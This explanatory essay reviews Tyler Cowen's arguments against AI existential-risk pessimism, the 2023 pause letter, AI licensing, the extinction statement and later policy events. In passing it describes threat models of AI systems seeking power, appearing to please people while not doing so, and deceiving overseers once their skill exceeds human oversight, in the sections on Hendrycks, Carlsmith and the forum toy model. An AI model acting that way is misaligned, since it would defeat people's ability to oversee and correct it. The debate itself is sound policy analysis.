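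Cowen refused to debate how AI works, but others who shared his conclusion did. *AI risks* (2023), a post on the blog Further or Alternatively, divided dangerous things into those that hurt people unprompted, such as hippos and asteroids, and those that need a careless or malicious user, such as knives. It classed AI as a very sharp knife, arguing that computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without once resisting being switched off. It added that even the chatbot Sydney, for all its talk of feelings, stopped when Microsoft stopped it.

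This argument is better than radical agnosticism in one respect, because evidence can count against it. But it was about programs that respond only when a person types something. Mowshowitz noted that developers were already turning GPT into agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, and it is much less clear that the comparison to knives applies to those.

Cowen may have an unstated reason of this more concrete kind. In *AI #13*, Mowshowitz listed him among people who think intelligence doesn't matter very much, and that even an AI far more intelligent than humans would therefore have no decisive advantage. That fits Cowen's view that talent is valuable but getting things done is difficult. If slow institutions and the need for experiments hold back a brilliant economist, they may hold back a hostile AI too. But this is a prediction about how AGI will behave, so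 Cowen would have to defend it as a prediction.

### The end of stability

Cowen's second argument starts from two facts about the lives of nearly all living Americans: the United States has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and technology has not changed in a truly radical way. He thought that Ukraine and Taiwan might end the first condition and that AI was about to end the second. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and he answered that nobody can stay on the ground. For him, the question was whether the world would get something in return for the stability it was already losing.

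Cowen argued that AI offers large benefits in return for its risks, including help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American dominance. He thought that if Americans waited, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. He saw no hope of an international agreement, because governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

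Alexander's reply addressed none of this, as Cowen complained, but the last two of Mowshowitz's disagreements did. Mowshowitz doubted that Americans had been living outside history, given smartphones, the internet and the spring of 2020. In response to the plane comparison, he said that if everyone really had to board a plane eventually, he would start working on airline safety.

Mowshowitz also objected that the race with China has no bearing on how dangerous AGI is. He illustrated this with numbers he did not endorse. Suppose that humanity dies with 50% probability if America builds AGI first and 75% if China does. Then America should race, if those are the only choices, but it would still be taking a 50% chance of killing everyone. He wanted people who favour racing to say so "with heavy hearts". Arguing that America should go ahead is different from arguing that doing so is safe, and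 Cowen shifts between the two in his essay without much warning.

Aschenbrenner accepted almost all of the second argument, agreeing that America must beat China and that stability was over. But he compared AGI to a weapon more powerful than nuclear arms, and recalled Cold War false alarms in which stray geese nearly set off a launch. He argued that rushing to build such a weapon made controlling it more important, and that nobody yet knew how to control an AI more capable than its makers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, which he considered optimistic but still frightening.

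Cowen was less far from this than his tone suggests, since he supported alignment research and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

### The demand for a model

Cowen had said that arguing back on the pessimists' terms was a mistake, and in April he asked them to argue on his terms instead. For *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, he asked GPT-4 to name the leading refereed paper, in a leading science journal, with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. Its answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but acknowledged that the report had no such model and the book was not a journal article. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He noted that chatbots tend to invent references, so it is informative when one fails to produce any. He had also asked people who ought to know, and one replied that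 there were "zero" such papers.

Cowen thought that if the chance of extinction were 99%, 80%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He suggested that people worried about AI doom submit a paper with such a model to *Nature* or *Science*, publish the referees' reports if it was rejected, and then try a lesser journal. He conceded that the lack of a paper did not prove them wrong.

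Cowen's most detailed version of the challenge was *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!*, which addressed Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who put the chance of doom above 80%. Hendrycks had argued in a paper that competition will weaken safety measures, so companies and armies will keep whichever AIs compete best. He added that natural selection generally favours selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even if nobody designs them that way and some AIs are safe. Cowen observed that evolutionary biology is full of formal models, and named two assumptions that any model of this process should include.

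The first is that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them. They preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, and few employers want a ruthless assistant. So for some time, AIs should evolve to be agreeable.

The second comes from the economics of contracts. An owner often can't see how hard a worker is trying, but can pay according to results. Suppose effort *e* produces output worth *e* on average and costs the worker *e*²/2. A worker who keeps all the output chooses *e* = 1, for a net gain of 1/2. The owner can collect that gain by charging a fixed fee in advance. This works if the worker doesn't mind risk. A risk-averse worker will want protection from bad luck, perhaps by keeping only half the output in return for a lower fee. That worker chooses *e* = 1/2, and the net gain falls to 3/8, three-quarters of the maximum. Cowen suggested that people could write contracts like these for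 AIs. Risk-averse AIs would shirk somewhat, and if they shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

These are good questions for Hendrycks, whose paper Cowen criticized for discussing incentives mainly through two odd stories, one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine to rescue them. But both assumptions leave out the case the pessimists fear. People can only select AIs that seem to please them, and that works only while they can tell which ones really do. A contract works on an agent that wants something the owner can withhold, and an AI able to take what it wants has no reason to earn it. Cowen limited both assumptions to the early period, so a model built on them might show a pleasant first decade and leave open what comes after.

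A commenter on the forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* (2023) described building something like this, a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. According to the commenter, Cowen agreed that it was cool but "not actual evidence".

That is a reasonable verdict on a toy model, but it leaves open what he would have accepted. In May he repeated the challenge on EconTalk, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He said that Covid and climate change had models people could inspect and test against data, but that twenty years of discussion about AGI had not produced one. Epidemiologists, though, could draw on earlier epidemics, and climate scientists have long temperature records, while there are no data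 on AGI. The forum post linked to a prediction market on whether anyone would meet the challenge by 15 October 2023, to be decided by whether Cowen publicly said someone had.

Cowen's demand for a refereed model also seems to conflict with his March essay. If nobody can foresee these futures, a refereed model can't reliably forecast them. He can hold both views consistently by saying that he doesn't know the probability of doom, and that anybody who claims to know it is 80% should show their working or admit that they don't know either. This is fair to Hendrycks but less effective against Aschenbrenner, whose 5% requires no such confidence. It applies equally to Cowen, who has published no model showing that the good will outweigh the bad.

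One commenter in the same thread used Cowen's March position against his April one, arguing that so much is unknown about the paths AI might take that any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Hayek's Nobel lecture. Another respondent to the challenge imagined somebody ten million years ago trying to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extend. The modeller would have had to guess that the apes' descendants would invent weapons, which would have made the model a story.

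Some parts of the problem are easier to formalise, such as whether an AI that improves itself would take off or level off. If each round of improvement makes it 10% better, thirty rounds make it about 17 times as good. If the gains instead halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it never gets much more than 20% better. Both sides could learn from evidence about which pattern holds, though it could not give them a probability of extinction.

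Others answered that a model already existed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the danger into six premises, which run from people being able to build powerful AI that pursues goals to such systems seizing power and this being a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

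Carlsmith's argument is explicit enough for a critic to say which number is wrong, and Cowen's essay offers nothing comparable. But the numbers are Carlsmith's judgements, so they would not satisfy someone who wants data. The result also depends on how the author divides the argument. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, but someone who splits one of them in two and, out of habit, gives both halves 80% gets 21%. A commenter on the forum post made a related complaint, that an argument requiring every premise to be true is the wrong structure for a danger that could arise in several ways.

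Economists have since begun to write formal papers on the subject. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis discussed one by Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, which presents scenarios of both extinction and growth. Pethokoukis read it as a sign that some people worried about AI want to end its development altogether. Such papers can be used to estimate how much growth is worth giving up to avoid a given probability of extinction, but Cowen had asked for a model that produces that probability.

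### Tabarrok's baby

Tabarrok's view of the risk was separate from Cowen's. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #13* that Tabarrok wanted to see that the "AI baby" was dangerous before anyone strangled it in its crib. Unlike a radical agnostic, Tabarrok accepted that people could learn that AI is dangerous, but he wanted them to learn it before they acted. Mowshowitz replied that by the time there was proof, the baby would probably have left the crib, and that Tabarrok had not said what evidence would persuade him while there was still time.

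## Why Cowen opposed a pause and new AI regulators

Two days after Cowen's essay on existential risk, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduced the text on a forum for effective altruists.

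The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm.

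### Why a temporary pause might last

In his Marginal Revolution reply, *The permanent pause?*, Cowen thought few people opposed most of the proposed safeguards, but he doubted that the US government could supply them. He asked whether regulation worked well even in simpler fields, how the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt ceiling crisis, and whether AI might end up with a regulator "as good as the CDC". The last question was a joke about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose faulty test kits held up American Covid testing in early 2020.

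He also complained that the signatories showed no awareness of public choice, the branch of economics that studies how politicians, officials and voters respond to their incentives. An official who approves a harmful AI model can expect an angry hearing in Congress, but hardly anyone complains if the official delays a model that would have helped to find a cancer drug, because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. So even an honest regulator will tend to delay too much. Companies have incentives too, and a commenter in Stein-Perlman's thread pointed out that Musk had registered a new AI company on 9 March, less than three weeks before the letter appeared.

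Cowen also quoted an old Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. In his Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, he described how a pause might drag on. Merely announcing one would attract attention from regulators and Congress, and politicians would then polarise the issue. He asked what proof would allow work to resume.

The letter's wording supports him on this. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months and wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive. Nobody could have shown that about GPT-5 by the end of September 2023. Even Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter, worried that this burden of proof came close to a ban.

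*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several moratoriums that ended quickly and notes that others turned into indefinite bans. The short ones include the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the US pause in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although the second lasted three years, which is not especially quick. According to the essay, an indefinite AI pause is still somewhat plausible and would be much worse than a brief one. Cowen's saying is too strong as a rule, but the risk he identified was real.

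### What six months would have cost

Mowshowitz answered that the pause only required at most four organisations to agree not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and was not a government programme. No other organisation could have trained such a model in that time. He argued that progress would hardly slow, because the four could go on collecting data and improving their methods. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 six months late, the model would benefit from almost six months of improvements in methods.

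Mowshowitz thought the pause mattered because it would show that rival laboratories could cooperate, which they might need to do later when the danger was greater. He compared demanding a full political plan from a two-page letter to refusing to call for a ceasefire until both sides had agreed on trade. He added that if good institutions take a long time to build, people should start early.

Cowen was wrong to write that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this first step. The letter's signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. The laboratories did not pause, which left a government moratorium as the remaining option in the proposal, and Cowen was right to ask how Congress would run one.

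Otherwise the two men agreed more than their tone suggests. Cowen wrote that a delay would accomplish very little, and Mowshowitz also expected little direct effect. Mowshowitz valued the pause mainly as a precedent, which is largely why Cowen feared it. But a six-month pause that changes so little can't also do much damage to national security, so Cowen's argument holds only if the pause would last longer or bind only Americans.

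The features that make a pause less burdensome also make it less effective. In 2026 a commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, considered a rule that limited a developer to 1/52 of the usual computing power. A three-week training run would then take three years, but the commenter thought several months of work on efficiency would probably cut that to one year.

Commenters in Stein-Perlman's thread replied to Cowen's argument about hostile foreign powers. Geoffrey Miller, who had signed the letter, wrote that Americans had justified the atomic bomb by pointing to Germany and the hydrogen bomb by pointing to the Soviet Union, and that neither rival was anywhere close to building one. He was right about Germany, but the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb about three years after the Americans did. Another commenter doubted that China would race ahead, reasoning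 that an AI it could not control would wreck its ambitions.

Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* noted that by 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, was unsettling the American industry with a cheaper model. Cowen was right to take Chinese competition seriously, though DeepSeek's success doesn't show how much harm a six-month pause in 2023 would have done. His warning that talented staff would leave American companies applies only to a pause that some laboratories ignore, because the staff would need somewhere to go.

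Cowen also asked whether developers can improve their safety testing if they stop making progress. He returned to this question in May, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology. In *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), he argued that the best way to create safety is to build systems and fix problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". He thought knowing how to build AI did not make someone an expert on its wider effects. He also wanted a cost-benefit analysis that included AI's possible help against cancer, asteroids and climate change.

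Cowen acknowledged that his view rested on his prior beliefs that decentralised societies are fairly robust, national rivalries are permanent, and intelligence is not the dominant factor in social affairs. People who reject those beliefs have little reason to accept his conclusion.

Testers need something to test, and Microsoft learned about Sydney's behaviour by letting the public use it. But the signatories would have left researchers free to study GPT-4, which was about two weeks old and which nobody understood well, so safety work would not have run out of material in six months. Fixing problems along the way also works only if people survive them, so the dispute still depends on whether AI could cause human extinction.

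### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). He proposed a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

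The day before, on EconTalk, Cowen had asked who in government could make the problem better. He ruled out the Federal Trade Commission, which he thought had been wrong about concentration in social media. He thought the Commerce Department might be tolerable because it might not do much. But it had little expertise in AI and tended to look for national champions, in his view, so it would be a poor choice if the problem needed solving.

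The economics blog Knowledge Problem quoted these remarks in *ShackledAI*, a post about Altman's testimony, and added a reason to be wary of his proposal. A company can gain from a regulation that costs it money if the regulation hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a licence requires $20 million a year in tests and legal work. That is 2% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year, but twice the sales of a start-up that sells $10 million. The large company does even better if the rules require tests it already runs.

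In *AI #12*, Mowshowitz doubted that this was Altman's main motive and noted that Altman held no equity in OpenAI. Hanson thought that a chief executive's apparent sincerity should have little effect on how people view dominant firms that seek regulation. That seems right, because a licence would burden a start-up just as heavily if Altman were sincere.

Mowshowitz agreed that industries capture their regulators. He wrote that he too would oppose regulating AI if he saw no risk that it would kill everyone or take control of the future. So he and Cowen disagree more about what AI might do than about regulators.

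The hearing gave some support to Cowen's case against new regulators. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman did not clearly correct him. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

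European legislators were drafting an AI Act. Mowshowitz quoted at length a critic who thought the May draft would effectively ban American companies from letting outside developers build on their generative models. Mowshowitz himself saw no sign that the drafters had considered existential risk. Politicians with power over AI will probably use that power to address complaints from their voters and local industries, which may have little to do with the danger that the pause letter's signatories feared.

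### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but no leader from Meta did. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia among the signatories.

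The organisers wanted the risk recognised as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was not too early to put guardrails and institutions in place, and compared the moment to the period before the atomic bomb.

Cowen predicted that the statement would produce more backlash than agreement. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, he said he did not believe that AI on its current path posed an extinction risk, but most of his column was about politics. His best argument was that the word "extinction" was likely to help the signatories' opponents. The more people describe AI as an overwhelming power, he argued, the more likely the national security establishment is to take charge of it. The establishment's priority is to defeat foreign adversaries, and it doubts that anyone could enforce an international agreement on China or Russia. It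 would therefore push for faster American development, which Cowen himself favoured.

His other reasons were more tactical. Many signatories were building the technology, so the public would ask why they didn't just stop. Cowen thought they could legitimately answer that less responsible people might replace them, but he didn't expect this to persuade anyone. Many of the best-known signatories came from the West Coast, with others from Toronto and Britain, and he thought a congressional aide would wonder why community bankers and car dealers hadn't signed. He also thought it unwise to link AI to pandemics, for which the United States was still unprepared after more than a million deaths, and he expected AI risk to end up as a slogan on T-shirts.

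He also objected that the signatories recommended nothing, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have proposals for deflecting it. This is a little harsh, given that he had dismissed the pause letter's list of proposals two months earlier. In a survey that Mowshowitz described in *AI #12*, more than 90% of experts on AI safety and governance agreed on many specific practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Cowen could fairly reply that no such proposals accompanied the statement.

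### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Cowen's column *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* appeared the next day, when people were attributing the firing partly to a dispute about safety. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* later concluded that the nonprofit structure had failed to restrain the business.

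In his column, reprinted in the Bangkok Post (2023), Cowen tried to reassure readers that AI was no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war. This was an odd comparison for a critic of the extinction statement, since its signatories had also grouped AI with nuclear war. He thought AI was more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it, because it would improve science, which would help against the other dangers, including engineered germs. But he conceded that nobody has a scientific way to measure the net effect.

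He also wanted to replace the question "What is your 'p' for doom?" with "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" His answer was to make it better and safer. This advice is useful for someone who can't affect whether development continues, but less so for a government or a company's board, which may be able to stop at least some of it.

The column's main new argument was about financial markets. If AI were going to end the world, investors could probably profit for a time beforehand by betting on turmoil and falling share prices. Few experienced traders were making that bet, and most of the pessimists Cowen asked had not changed their own investments.

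Market calm is evidence against the belief that doom is near and almost certain, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller risks. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 5% chance over 20 years comes to about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect among everything else that moves prices. A pessimist might also expect AI to make companies very profitable before anything goes wrong, in which case a bet against shares would lose money for years.

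By 20 November, 505 of OpenAI's 700 employees had told the board to resign. That day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would join Microsoft, while promising to keep working with OpenAI. Cowen posted the announcement under the title "Solving for the Equilibrium" (New Savanna, 2023). Economists use the phrase to mean working out where things settle once everyone has responded. Within days Altman was back in charge of OpenAI. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not stop the staff from following him to Microsoft, which had plenty of money and computers.

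### How the predictions turned out

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Mowshowitz read the whole text for *On the Executive Order* and found that it mostly demanded reports, nearly all from within the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The main federal AI measure of 2023 therefore proved temporary, although a president can cancel an order far more easily than Congress can abolish an agency. Later events gave more support to Cowen's fear that the issue would become politicised. The investor Marc Andreessen said that the technology establishment had backed Trump because of the Biden administration's approach to AI.

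In May 2024 Cowen declared in a column that the AI safety movement had died that month. The column, published in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), said the movement had peaked with the pause letter. Senate leader Chuck Schumer's working group had just published a plan that emphasised research funding and keeping America's lead over China. AI companies were competing harder than ever, and share prices were at new highs. Cowen added in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) that safety work would continue but "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

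Some of his evidence was weak. He cited a paper by Acemoglu that predicted only modest economic gains from AI, but a forecast of output is not evidence about extinction, and Acemoglu had signed the pause letter. He also noted that Bostrom's new book was more optimistic. In that book, Bostrom considers what people would do with their lives if AI went well, which is different from predicting that it will.

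Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #65* that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned that month, and one publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. Cowen said he had drafted the column before the controversies at OpenAI and that his argument did not depend on them.

Cowen was right that Washington wanted to speed AI up. He also called the hundreds of bills in state legislatures the biggest obstacle to AI, and expected them to lead to federal consolidation, as such rushes had in the past. California's governor vetoed the bill Cowen had cited as an example, then signed a lighter one in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to restrain state AI laws. Congress had still not settled the matter in October 2026. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic at the time would have overridden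 some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Cowen's prediction about the national security establishment looks more accurate than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force and put the director of national intelligence in charge of it, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

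Cowen wrongly expected the public to turn against the people warning about AI. Much of the hostility has instead gone to the companies building it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Car dealers and community bankers, whom Cowen found missing among the signatories in 2023, may well agree by now with those who signed.

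But few of them have joined the movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2026 protest in San Francisco where the whole crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages, even though demonstrations are popular there and antagonism towards AI companies is growing.
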